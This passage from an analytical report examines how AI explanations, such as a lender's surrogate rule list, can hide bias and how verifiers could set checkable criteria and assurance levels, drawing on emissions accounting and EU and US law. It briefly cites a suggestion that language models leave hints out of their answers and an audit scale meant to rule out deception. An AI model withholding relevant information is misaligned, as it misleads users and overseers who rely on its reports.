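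Most of these participants were students or members of the public with no access to the system. The experiments are weaker evidence about a bank's technical staff or a regulator, who can ask for more than these participants were given.

### Deliberate deception and honest error

A developer who tries twenty explanations and publishes the one with the smallest gap is deceiving readers, while one who publishes a misleading result from the default method in good faith has made an error. Both explanations mislead the refused applicant, but a verifier who looked only for dishonesty would approve the second.

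Honest error is probably common, since practitioners choose so arbitrarily between conflicting methods. Correll and colleagues stress that explanations can mislead even when no one means to deceive. Young suggests that language models leave hints out of their answers as a side effect of training, which may reward them for being correct but not for being candid.

The explanation alone rarely shows whether the developer hid the bias deliberately or by accident. The developer's working records reveal more, especially records of alternatives it tried and rejected. Intent also affects how far the verifier can rely on the developer's other statements.

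### Evidence from real products

Published research contains little evidence that developers deliberately use explanations to hide bias in real products, though the fairwashing and bail experiments show that it is possible. Studies of real products have found false and incomplete explanations, but that alone does not show that developers meant to hide bias.

TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, but some of these explanations are false. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested them with automated accounts. An account that had never posted a comment received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. Other explanations, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, were too general to be much use. The study does not establish why the false explanations appeared or whether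 they concealed bias.

Facebook's explanations of its advertisements could have hidden discrimination. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues placed their own advertisements and compared their targeting criteria with the explanations people received. Facebook showed at most one of the characteristics the researchers had chosen, and it appeared to pick the most common. If an advertiser had targeted people by a sensitive characteristic and a more common one, the explanation would have mentioned only the more common one. The study did not show that Facebook intended this or that advertisers took advantage of it.

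Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors of hiring tools often made unsubstantiated claims about how they reduced bias, though such claims may still be true.

Few cases have been proven, but this is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because outsiders can seldom compare an explanation with the system behind it. A refused loan applicant, for example, has nothing to compare the lender's explanation with. Mousavi and colleagues could make the comparison because they controlled the accounts, and Andreou and colleagues could make it because they had placed the advertisements.

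## Turning an explanation into claims that can be checked

Access to a system is of little use to a verifier who does not know what to check it against. The claim "Our system does not consider race" can mean several things, and a developer whose system fails a test of one meaning can reply that they meant another. The verifier therefore has to define the claim and the criteria for judging it before seeing any results.

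Assurance standards make this a condition of taking the job. Under ISSA 5000, as the IAASB explains, the company must have used suitable criteria, such as a framework from a recognised organisation, and the verifier must expect to be able to get the evidence. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025) calls the standard "framework neutral", meaning that it supplies no criteria of its own and works with any that are suitable. A company that reports its emissions can take criteria from a published framework, but a developer that explains an AI system will usually have to write some. According to ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, a glossary for auditors, criteria written by the company carry no presumption of suitability, so the verifier has to examine them before relying on them.

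Lam and colleagues argue that audit criteria should be conditions an auditor can observe or verify, and that they should lead to an unambiguous opinion based on evidence the auditor can realistically obtain. The criteria should also be public, so that readers know what the system passed. They warn that without agreed procedures, the quality of audits will vary and auditors may face liability for false assurance.

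### Five qualities of suitable criteria

The international standards require criteria to have five qualities. Each rules out something that a developer might otherwise do.

Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps the reader make a decision. The average importance of each input across 1,000 applicants may help a bank choose between two systems, but a refused applicant can learn almost nothing from it about what to change.

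Criteria are complete when they leave out nothing that could reasonably change the reader's decision. A promise of only "fidelity of at least 90%" is incomplete, because the lender's rule list meets it at 91% while showing less than half the real approval gap. According to ciferi, criteria lack completeness more often than any other quality, since they can look well defined and still omit something important.

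Criteria are reliable if different verifiers would reach much the same answer in the same circumstances. "The explanation reflects the main factors" fails this test because SHAP and LIME can rank the factors differently for the same decision. A reliable version would specify the method, its settings and the set of applicants used for comparison.

Neutrality means freedom from bias. A pass mark of 90% is not neutral if the developer chose it after measuring 91%. The verifier can ask when the developer set the pass mark and which other measures it tried.

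Criteria are understandable if readers will not interpret them in very different ways. A rule list described as "91% faithful" agrees with the system about 91% of borrowers. Many readers will think the list is right about 91% of borrowers, but the system it agrees with may be wrong.

A reliable criterion can be hard to understand. Few applicants, for example, will understand one that specifies the version of SHAP and the comparison group. A developer may therefore need a precise set of claims for regulators and a simpler set for applicants. The verifier then has to check that the simpler claims do not imply more than the precise ones support.

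### How the Greenhouse Gas Protocol made emissions assurable

Emissions reporting once had the same problem. The US registry let a utility choose its own boundary and baseline, so a verifier could have confirmed the figures and left them just as misleading. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development first published in 2001, replaced many of these choices with rules.

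A company first decides which operations count as its own, based on either its share of ownership or whether it controls them, and must apply the same approach throughout. It then sorts its emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources it owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers all other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products. The main corporate standard requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2. A company that leaves out a source must disclose the omission and give a reason. Under these rules, the utility that reported only its new gas unit would have had to count its coal plants too.

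The protocol also covers sales of polluting plants. Suppose a company emits 10 million tonnes in its base year, then sells a plant that accounts for 3 million, so its emissions appear to fall by 30%. Under the protocol, a company that makes a significant sale has to recalculate its base-year emissions as if it had never owned the plant. The base becomes 7 million tonnes, and the sale no longer counts as a reduction.

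As a rule of thumb, the protocol's guidance on verification treats an error as materially misleading if it exceeds 5% of the total for the part of the company under examination. This threshold is a convention, and a smaller error might matter to a company that only just meets a legal limit. But with it, the company and its verifier know in advance roughly how much error is too much.

The rules leave companies some room for selection. Companies pick their own base year, although they must give reasons, and the corporate standard makes Scope 3 optional even where it accounts for most of a company's emissions. Even so, two verifiers with the same fuel bills should reach similar totals, and either could call a missing coal plant an error without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone.

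### Rewriting "our system does not consider race"

The developer's sentence contains at least four claims: about the inputs the system receives, inputs that stand in for race, the outcomes for each group, and coverage, meaning the cases for which the other claims hold. A checkable version for the lender, with invented thresholds, might look like this.

| Subject | Checkable claim | What would refute it |
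|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No record of race, and nothing calculated from one, enters the system in training or in use | A race field anywhere in the data |
| Stand-in inputs | Changing only the postcode reverses fewer than 1 decision in 100 | More reversals in a test |
| Outcomes | Approval rates for the two groups differ by no more than 5 percentage points | The real gap of 13 points |
| Coverage | The other claims hold for every application received from January to June | Applications that the developer left out |

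The lender's system could satisfy the first claim and fail the third. A developer could truthfully publish only the first, but a reader who has the list of all four can see which ones are missing.

The claim about stand-ins is the hardest to write. Income and debts often differ between groups, so almost no credit system could keep a promise that nobody could guess an applicant's group from the inputs. The table uses a narrower claim about what the system does with one input. Other likely stand-ins would need their own claims, and claims about single inputs would miss two inputs that reveal race only in combination. If the developer thinks an input is legitimate, it can disclose that the system uses it. The verifier can then measure the effect and leave regulators and courts to decide whether it is justified.

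Checking the outcome claim requires knowing or estimating each applicant's race. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask, with exceptions such as home loans, so a US claim would often have to say how the developer estimated it. In the EU, a new Article 4a of the AI Act lets developers process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article does not oblige them to look for bias, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) points out, so a developer may choose not to measure the gap.

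Coverage can change the answer even if every other figure is right. Suppose a fraud filter had rejected another 100 applications before they reached the system, 20 from the first group and 80 from the second. Counting them, approvals would be 250 out of 520 (48.1%) and 185 out of 580 (31.9%), and the gap would grow from 13 points to 16.2. Applicants rejected by the filter would probably consider it part of the system.

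### How much fidelity is enough

Developers tend to publish fidelity because it is a single number and often a high one. Aïvodji and colleagues count a surrogate as fairwashing if its fidelity is high and its unfairness is significantly lower than the system's, but they do not set a threshold for high fidelity. The right threshold depends on how far the surrogate could misstate something the reader cares about, such as the approval gap.

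Let *F* be the fidelity and *p* the smaller group's share of all applicants. Among *N* applicants, the surrogate gets (1 − *F*) × *N* decisions wrong. Each wrong decision in the smaller group changes that group's approval rate by 1 ÷ (*p* × *N*). A wrong decision in the larger group has less effect because it is a smaller fraction of that group. The worst case is therefore one in which all the errors fall in the smaller group and point the same way:

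*largest possible misstatement of the gap = (1 − F) ÷ p*

The lender's two groups are equal in size, so *p* is 0.5. With a fidelity of 91%, the list could misstate the gap by up to 0.09 ÷ 0.5, or 18 percentage points. A real gap of 13 points could be missing from the list, or even appear to favour the other group.

Many of the list's errors cancel out, so it distorts the gap less than it could. On balance, it adds 20 approvals in the second group and removes 16 in the first. These 36 decisions out of 1,000 reduce the gap from 13 points to 5.8. A list that made only those 36 errors would have a fidelity of 96.4% and would understate the gap by the same amount.

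Smaller minorities need much higher fidelity.

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Fidelity that keeps the error within 5 points | Fidelity that keeps it within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.5% | 99% |
| 20% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 99.75% | 99.9% |

The tolerance is a question of materiality, and 5 points may be too generous. Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule does not govern lending, but some readers will apply it anyway. The lender fails this test with a real ratio of 0.74, although the rule list's ratio of 0.88 would pass. Approving 15 more applicants in the second group would lift the real ratio to 0.80, so a surrogate with 98.5% fidelity could show a pass where the lender fails while misstating the gap by 3 points.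 A verifier should therefore set the tolerance based on which thresholds readers use and how close the system is to them.

The formula gives a worst case, and an honestly chosen surrogate will usually do better. The formula is most useful to someone who has only the published fidelity figure and cannot rule out that the developer searched for a list that would look good. A verifier with the decision records can calculate both gaps and require the developer to publish them together.

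Neither approach shows that the surrogate identifies the inputs the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match every decision while using different inputs, so a claim about inputs needs separate evidence.

### Whether there is anything to certify

Some researchers doubt that better criteria can make explanations checkable. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that a complex system's decision has no single correct explanation. The explanation depends on the method, its settings and the cases chosen for comparison, and nothing about the system determines which choice is right. This may not matter to an engineer debugging her own system, but a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and the lender can choose the explanation that suits it without stating anything false.

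Even with only two inputs, as in the invented SHAP example, income counted for more if it came before debt than after it, and the SHAP value was the average of the two. Each figure is correct under its own rule, and inspecting the system further would not reveal what income "really" contributed.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that a perfectly faithful explanation would amount to the system itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If explanations are wrong for one person in ten, nobody who receives one can be sure theirs is right. Rudin would rather require systems simple enough to need no separate explanation. On this view, assurance could do harm, because a verifier's signature would make an arbitrary choice of explanation look official.

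A specific claim can be false even if no explanation is uniquely right, so the argument holds only for claims about "the reason" for a decision. If a developer says that postcode plays no part, and changing only the postcode reverses a decision, the claim is false under every explanation method. TikTok told an account that it had commented on similar videos when it had never posted a comment, and showing that this was untrue requires no theory of explanation.

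Verifiers can also assure a figure that depends on a convention. Suppose a company owns 40% of a power plant that emits 1 million tonnes a year, and another firm controls it. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the company reports 400,000 tonnes if it counts by ownership and none if it counts by control. The plant emits the same amount either way, but the company's share depends on the rule. Verifiers can assure either figure because the company has to state which rule it used and apply it everywhere.

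This reply works much better for some kinds of claim than for others. It works for counts, such as approval rates, and for denials that the system uses some input, although a test can refute such a denial more easily than prove it. It also works for claims about what would have changed a decision, such as "you would have been approved with £2,000 less debt", because the verifier can run the altered application. It helps little with "income was the main reason". A verifier can confirm that SHAP ranks income first under the stated settings, but most applicants would take the claim to mean much more than that.

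Bordt and colleagues' worry about opposing interests also partly applies here. A developer who cannot submit false claims may still choose which true ones to submit, just as companies chose which pollutants to publish. The best remedy is a list of required claims written by someone other than the developer. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol provides such a list for emissions, but no equivalent for AI explanations is generally accepted.

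### What the law requires of an explanation

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues complained that European law did not specify precisely what made an explanation "valid", and called this a loophole for dishonest companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since closed part of that loophole in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and withheld further details, citing trade secrecy. But the score and other information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found clear signs that the explanation contradicted the facts.

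That court had appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that people subject to such automated decisions have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the result the agency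 gave CK differed from the result of its real profiling, the agency had to explain the difference.

A verifier can use the words "actually applied" as a criterion, because they rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. The Court's suggestion about different data could also lead to testable claims. But the ruling concerns explanations to individuals. It sets no tolerance for error, does not require figures for each group, and does not expressly entitle people to enough information to check the explanation themselves. If a company pleads trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An outsider therefore sees the evidence, but only when there is a dispute.

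Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems and has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Whoever uses the system must give the explanation, so a lender would owe one even if another company had built the software.

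The start date of Article 86 is open to dispute. The amended act, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, has applied in general since 2 August 2026. For systems like the lender's, the EU postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it formally applies already. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so it could be argued that the right covers few systems, if any, until then. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exemption covers Article 86 too. Many people may therefore formally have the right but be unable to use it yet for the system that assessed them.

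BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also define "meaningful" in Article 86. Since the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, it may be most useful in cases the GDPR does not cover, such as when a loan officer makes the final decision with an AI system's help. BEUC wants official guidelines and warns that without them the right could become a formality.

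US law is more specific about reasons for refusing credit. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system scored. It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant might not see. These rules cover both truth and completeness, which most AI laws do not. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. But lenders still choose which group to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the stated reasons.

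### Standards on explainability

Standards bodies have described explainability more often than they have measured it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2021, lists four principles. A system should provide explanations, people should be able to understand them, they should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The third principle is close to faithfulness, but NIST set no pass mark for it, and following the principles is voluntary.

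IEEE, the engineers' association, took a more testable approach in its standard 7001, also from 2021. The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different audiences, including users, the public and accident investigators. A verifier could check whether a product reaches a given level, but the levels mostly concern what information people can get, and a false explanation might satisfy many of them. In 2025, ISO, the international standards body, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It describes different audiences' aims and the methods for meeting them, but doesn't specify how faithful an explanation must be.

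European standards written for the AI Act may eventually do more, but they are late, and the EU gave the delay as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. In the meantime, developers and verifiers have to agree on criteria for each engagement, so a bank comparing two assured systems cannot assume that both passed the same test.

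## Choosing limited or reasonable assurance and wording the conclusion

Two verifiers can apply the same criteria to the same explanation and do very different amounts of work. One might recount the approvals from a file the developer sends and interview a few engineers. Another might take the decisions from the lender's own database, rerun every application and read the engineers' working notes. Readers need to know how thorough the verifier was, so the terms of the engagement set a level of assurance, limited or reasonable, and the title of the verifier's report has to name it.

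ISSA 5000 often lists the rules for limited and reasonable assurance side by side. For subjects other than sustainability, IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) points to other standards such as ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance outside financial audits. A verifier of an AI explanation would probably work under ISAE 3000 but could easily adapt the steps in ISSA 5000.

### What the verifier does at each level

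The verifier first works out where the report is likely to be wrong. Under ISSA 5000 (in the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants), a verifier giving limited assurance assesses this risk for each disclosure as a whole. For reasonable assurance, the verifier assesses the risk separately for each assertion, meaning each claim the disclosure implies.

The lender's statement that approval rates differ by 13 points implies that the count includes every application, that each applicant is in the right group and that the decisions are final. A verifier who treats the statement as a single risk may check the arithmetic but not whether a fraud filter removed some applicants first.

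Reasonable assurance also requires more suspicion of managers. The verifier must assume that managers could override the company's safeguards and treat this as a high risk of fraud. The verifier therefore has to test the adjustments managers made while preparing the report and ask staff whether they noticed anything unusual.

The verifier next looks at the company's controls, which are internal checks such as a rule that a second engineer must approve any change to a published figure. For limited assurance, the verifier can learn about controls by asking questions, and need not examine a particular control unless they plan to test whether it works. For reasonable assurance, the verifier has to do more than ask questions: they must judge whether management has created a culture of honesty, identify the important controls, including those over computer systems, and confirm that these controls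 are well designed and in place.

Reasonable assurance requires the verifier to test whether controls worked throughout the year where no other evidence would be sufficient, but neither level always requires these tests. A verifier at either level can reuse a previous engagement's tests if the controls have not changed, but must repeat them at least every third engagement. A developer that often rebuilds its software will benefit little from this allowance.

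The levels differ most in the evidence the verifier gathers.

| Situation | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| A figure differs from what the verifier expected | Ask management why, then consider whether to do more | Ask management, get evidence for the answer and carry out other checks |
| The report contains an estimate | Judge whether the method is suitable and consistent | Test the method, assumptions and data, make an independent estimate, or look at later events |
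| Management adjusted figures while preparing the report | Ask about the material adjustments | Get evidence about them and test whether they were appropriate |
| The risk of error is especially high | Get more persuasive evidence | Get more persuasive evidence, including direct tests of the disclosure |

Under both limited and reasonable assurance, the verifier has to match the report to the underlying records. If something looks wrong under limited assurance, the verifier must investigate until they can say whether the report is materially misstated. The weakness of limited assurance is that the verifier checks less, and so will notice fewer things that need investigating.

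Limited assurance also covers a wide range. According to the IAASB's guide, it can raise readers' confidence to a degree that is barely "clearly more than inconsequential", or it can fall just short of reasonable assurance. The standard sets no minimum for the further checks a verifier makes after assessing the risks, so two limited assurance reports on the same explanation could rest on very different amounts of work. This is why ISSA 5000 requires a limited assurance report to summarize the work performed, which a reasonable assurance report doesn't need to do.

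Limited and reasonable assurance conclusions are also worded differently. In IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the model limited assurance report follows its negatively worded conclusion with a warning that this assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

If the verifier finds a material error that the company will not correct, it has to issue either a qualified conclusion, which approves the report except for a stated problem, or an adverse one, which rejects the report. A verifier who cannot get enough evidence may also issue a disclaimer, which gives no conclusion, or withdraw.

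### What a sample without errors shows

Suppose a verifier picks some of the lender's refusal letters at random, checks the stated reasons against the applicants' records and finds no errors. The strength of this evidence depends on how many letters the verifier checks.

If 5% of all the letters were wrong, each letter in the sample would have a 95% chance of being right. The chance that 59 letters would all be right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.8%. A verifier who finds 59 correct letters can therefore rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. With 32 letters the chance is about 19.4%, which gives 80% confidence. The general formula, rounded up to a whole number, is:

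*sample size = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − error rate to rule out)*

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed at 95% confidence | Cases needed at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 16 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 32 |
| Above 2% | 149 | 80 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 161 |

These numbers hold only if the sample contains no errors. To allow for one wrong letter and still rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the verifier has to increase the sample from 59 letters to 93.

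The standards set no percentages for assurance levels, so 95% and 80% are not definitions of reasonable and limited assurance. ISSA 5000 requires only a sample large enough to reduce the risk of an unrepresentative result to an "appropriately low level", and the wording is the same for both levels. The percentages also measure only sampling risk, not the risk that the verifier checked the letters against the wrong records.

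A sample that is large enough for all applicants together can be too small for one group. If the verifier draws 59 letters and about 30 went to people in the second group, finding no errors in those 30 rules out only error rates above 9.5% for that group, at 95% confidence. If a minority received a tenth of the letters, the sample would include about six sent to its members, and finding no errors in six letters rules out only error rates above 39%. To make the same statement about each group, the verifier needs 59 letters sent to each.

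Sampling matters less for AI systems than for factories. A verifier with access to the lender's system can recount all 1,000 decisions with little more effort than 59, and needs a sample mainly where a person has to judge each case, as with the refusal letters. For many claims about an AI system, the difference between limited and reasonable assurance therefore depends more on whose data the verifier accepts and how many ways of misleading readers they consider than on the number of cases they check. Even checking every application on the verifier's list would not reveal those missing from it.

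### Why the EU dropped reasonable assurance

The EU originally planned to move from limited to reasonable assurance. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required companies to get limited assurance on their sustainability reports, and the first companies reported under it in 2025. The European Commission was supposed to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 2026. It was also supposed to assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible for auditors and companies before adopting standards for it by October 2028.

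In February 2025 the Commission proposed keeping limited assurance. In its proposal (text on EU Monitor), it cited companies' concerns about the work of assurance providers and promised guidelines on which checks limited assurance requires. The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), removes the duty to adopt standards for reasonable assurance "to avoid an increase in the costs of assurance". It gives the Commission until 1 July 2027 to adopt standards for limited assurance. Until it adopts them, companies have to buy limited assurance without a common EU standard, and the directive acknowledges that this contributes to their problems.

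The case for reasonable assurance is that companies want readers to rely on sustainability figures much as they rely on financial accounts, which auditors check to that level. Donna Carmichael, Kazbi Soonawalla and Judith Stroehle, who studied assurance statements at Oxford's Saïd Business School, argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that reasonable assurance should be the default because limited assurance cannot make the reports credible. They accept that reasonable assurance costs much more. They also expected the EU's original law to improve auditors' methods even for limited assurance.

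The EU's other changes weaken the cost argument against requiring reasonable assurance. The same directive limits the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. BDO's *Sustainability reporting after Omnibus I* (2026) estimates that this removes about 90% of the companies the law would have covered. The directive describes the remaining companies as the most able to bear the costs of reporting, and the passage that drops reasonable assurance does not estimate the saving. However, reasonable assurance is harder to give on a whole sustainability report than on a few emissions figures, because the report includes forecasts and information from suppliers as well as fuel bills.

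The directive also allows companies to omit trade secrets and some commercially sensitive information under certain conditions, and these omissions are subject to assurance. A verifier therefore has to check whether each omission was allowed, as well as whether the published figures are right. AI developers often cite trade secrecy too, so verifiers of AI explanations would need a similar rule.

### California's emissions law

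California still plans to move to reasonable assurance. Under its law SB 253, US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue must report their own emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2). Akin's *California SB 253* (2026) gives the timetable as limited assurance for these figures from 2027 and reasonable assurance from 2030. The first reports were due on 10 November 2026, three months later than first planned. The state's regulator did not require even limited assurance for these reports, according to Miller Nash's *CARB Adopts Initial Regulations for SB 253 and SB 261*.

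The day before that deadline, a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge from business groups. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court let the Scope 1 and 2 rules stand for now because they require companies to disclose facts about their own operations. It held that the Scope 3 rules, which cover emissions from supply chains and the use of products, probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of the law can survive without the Scope 3 rules. If the law cannot, the requirement for reasonable assurance could disappear before any company has had to meet it.

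The same court found a companion law, SB 261, probably unconstitutional because it required companies to disclose subjective assessments of climate risk. If other courts reason the same way, a state could more easily require a lender to publish its approval rates than an opinion on whether its system is fair. Approval rates are also easier to assure.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Accountants' two levels of assurance reflect how much evidence the verifier gathered. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for audits of the leading AI companies that also reflects how much the auditor has to trust the company.

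| Level | What the auditor does | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and reports mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
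| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Cherry-picked results are a particular problem at the lowest level, because an auditor who relies on what the company chooses to share is unlikely to notice what it held back.

Auditors get more access at higher levels, which may include a model's internal workings, records of its training and of management decisions, and interviews with staff. Each step up presumably takes longer and costs more, and the paper calls for research to make the top two levels affordable as well as technically possible. It also warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions their findings depend on, and the findings should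 lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

The AAL scale does not correspond exactly to the accountants' limited and reasonable assurance. Even a reasonable assurance report must include a warning that the verifier is more likely to miss fraud than honest error, so it falls well short of AAL-4. Limited assurance varies so widely that some engagements might resemble AAL-1 and others AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues wrote about the safety and security of the most capable AI systems, not about credit decisions. A lender's system is usually much smaller and simpler, and an auditor might be able to examine all of it in a single engagement. The reasons the upper levels are unattainable at a leading AI laboratory may therefore not apply to a lender.

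### Which level an explanation needs

A higher level of assurance cannot make up for poor criteria, because the verifier only checks more thoroughly against the same criteria. If the only criterion for the lender's rule list is a fidelity of at least 90%, the list passes under both limited and reasonable assurance, and neither verifier has to mention that the list understates the approval gap.

It therefore matters whether the criteria require what accountants call fair presentation. Under some reporting frameworks, a company may have to disclose more than the specific requirements to give a fair picture, and the verifier has to consider the report's overall structure and content. Other frameworks require only compliance with a list of rules, so the verifier does not have to judge whether the report as a whole is fair. A verifier who still concludes that it is misleading must discuss this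 with management and decide whether to tell readers. An AI explanation can mislead without containing a false sentence, so its criteria should require fair presentation. No recognised framework for AI explanations includes this requirement, so the developer and verifier would have to add it themselves.

When the criteria are good, the choice between limited and reasonable assurance depends on the claim. A verifier can give reasonable assurance on approval rates and fidelity because it can recalculate them from the lender's records. This takes little work, so limited assurance is hard to justify for these claims.

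The level of assurance matters most for detecting cherry-picking. If a developer tried twenty rule lists and published the one with the smallest gap, the evidence is in its working records. A verifier giving limited assurance can ask how the developer chose the list, be told that it used the default settings, and have no particular reason to check further. Under the procedures for reasonable assurance, the verifier presumes that managers may interfere and is much more likely to examine the records. A claim that the list fairly represents the system therefore needs reasonable assurance.

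Some claims, such as a claim that nothing in the system stands in for race, may never reach reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance on the narrower claim about postcodes would be more useful to readers than weak assurance on the broad one.

ISSA 5000 permits different levels of assurance for different parts of a report, so a verifier could give reasonable assurance on the lender's counts and limited assurance on the rest. This would save money, but the company could then advertise the higher level as if it covered the whole report. The IAASB's guide stresses that readers must understand which information received which level. This is hard to make clear to a bank's procurement staff and nearly impossible to make clear to a refused applicant, who is likely to remember only that someone independent checked the explanation.

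The strongest argument for limited assurance is that a small developer may be unable to afford reasonable assurance. A recount of the approvals and a few interviews would still catch an invented figure. But a verifier who does only that should say so prominently, since a reader worried about hidden bias will probably assume the verifier looked for it.

### How assurance statements mislead

The Oxford researchers examined the sustainability reports that the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, published in 2020 and 2021. Of these companies, 73 had sought assurance. The verifiers' statements were hard to find because companies put them in 16 places and used 10 different names for a sustainability report. Few of the statements were longer than two pages, and only a handful of companies had paid for reasonable assurance on any of their figures.

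The investment company 3i wrote in its 2020 report that a consultancy had verified its emissions with reasonable assurance, but the consultancy's letter gave only limited assurance. 3i repeated the error in 2021 and corrected it in 2022. The researchers could not tell whether it was a copying mistake or an attempt to claim undeserved credit, but either would have misled readers who did not look up the letter.

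More often, the assurance covered much less than it seemed to. The housebuilder Taylor Wimpey published nearly 100 performance measures alongside an assurance statement that covered only three: Scope 1 emissions, Scope 2 emissions and energy data. Experian, a credit reporting company, spread its figures over 11 pages, but its verifier had checked only four of the figures. These were marked with a small raised "A", which was explained in a note in very small print. In such cases management usually chooses which figures the verifier examines.

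Some companies kept the details of their assurance from readers. The software company Avast announced an external audit of its emissions but told the researchers that the auditor's letter was confidential. The insurer Admiral sent them its verifier's statement, which referred readers to a second document, but declined to release that document. Severn Trent, a water company, published a letter that omitted which figures the verifier had checked, the level of assurance and the criteria used.

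United Utilities, another water company, said it had obtained assurance for a climate report. When the researchers asked what this covered, a spokesperson said it was assurance "of effective disclosure rather than assurance of data". The company maintains that its reporting makes the distinction clear. A developer could similarly have a verifier confirm that its explanation contains every section a template requires, without checking whether any of it is true.

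The packaging company Mondi was one good example. It obtained reasonable assurance for its Scope 1 and 2 emissions and energy use, and limited assurance for most other figures. Its verifier's report clearly stated the scope and criteria.

The study relied on published documents, and the researchers acknowledge that companies with confusing reports may still have measured their emissions carefully. The researchers are a little unfair to describe limited assurance as finding no "blatant evidence of fraud", because ISSA 5000 also requires the verifier to look for honest errors and follow up anything suspicious.

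ISSA 5000 would prevent some of these failures. The verifier's report must identify the level of assurance, the information it covers and the criteria. If the company wrote its own criteria, the verifier must state in the report where readers can find them. Severn Trent's letter would have failed on all three points. The verifier also has to read the rest of the document that will contain the report and ask the company to correct material inconsistencies, which might have caught 3i's mistake. But the standard binds only the verifier, so it could not have made Avast publish its auditor's letter or Taylor Wimpey submit more than three measures.

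An AI developer could produce the equivalent of Taylor Wimpey's report by publishing a rule list, a chart of SHAP values and several paragraphs about fairness under the heading "independently assured", when the verifier had checked only the fidelity figure. A report that lists what the verifier did not examine would make it harder to mislead readers this way.

### Two conclusions for the lender's explanation

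Suppose the lender's developer has improved its explanation. Alongside the rule list, the explanation now gives the approval gap for both the system (13 points) and the list (5.8 points). It also states that changing only the postcode reverses fewer than 1 in 100 decisions, and that a fraud filter rejects some applications before they reach the system. If the developer had refused to publish the system's gap, the verifier would have had to give a qualified or adverse conclusion and explain that the system's gap was more than twice the list's.

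With the gap published, a limited assurance report might read as follows.

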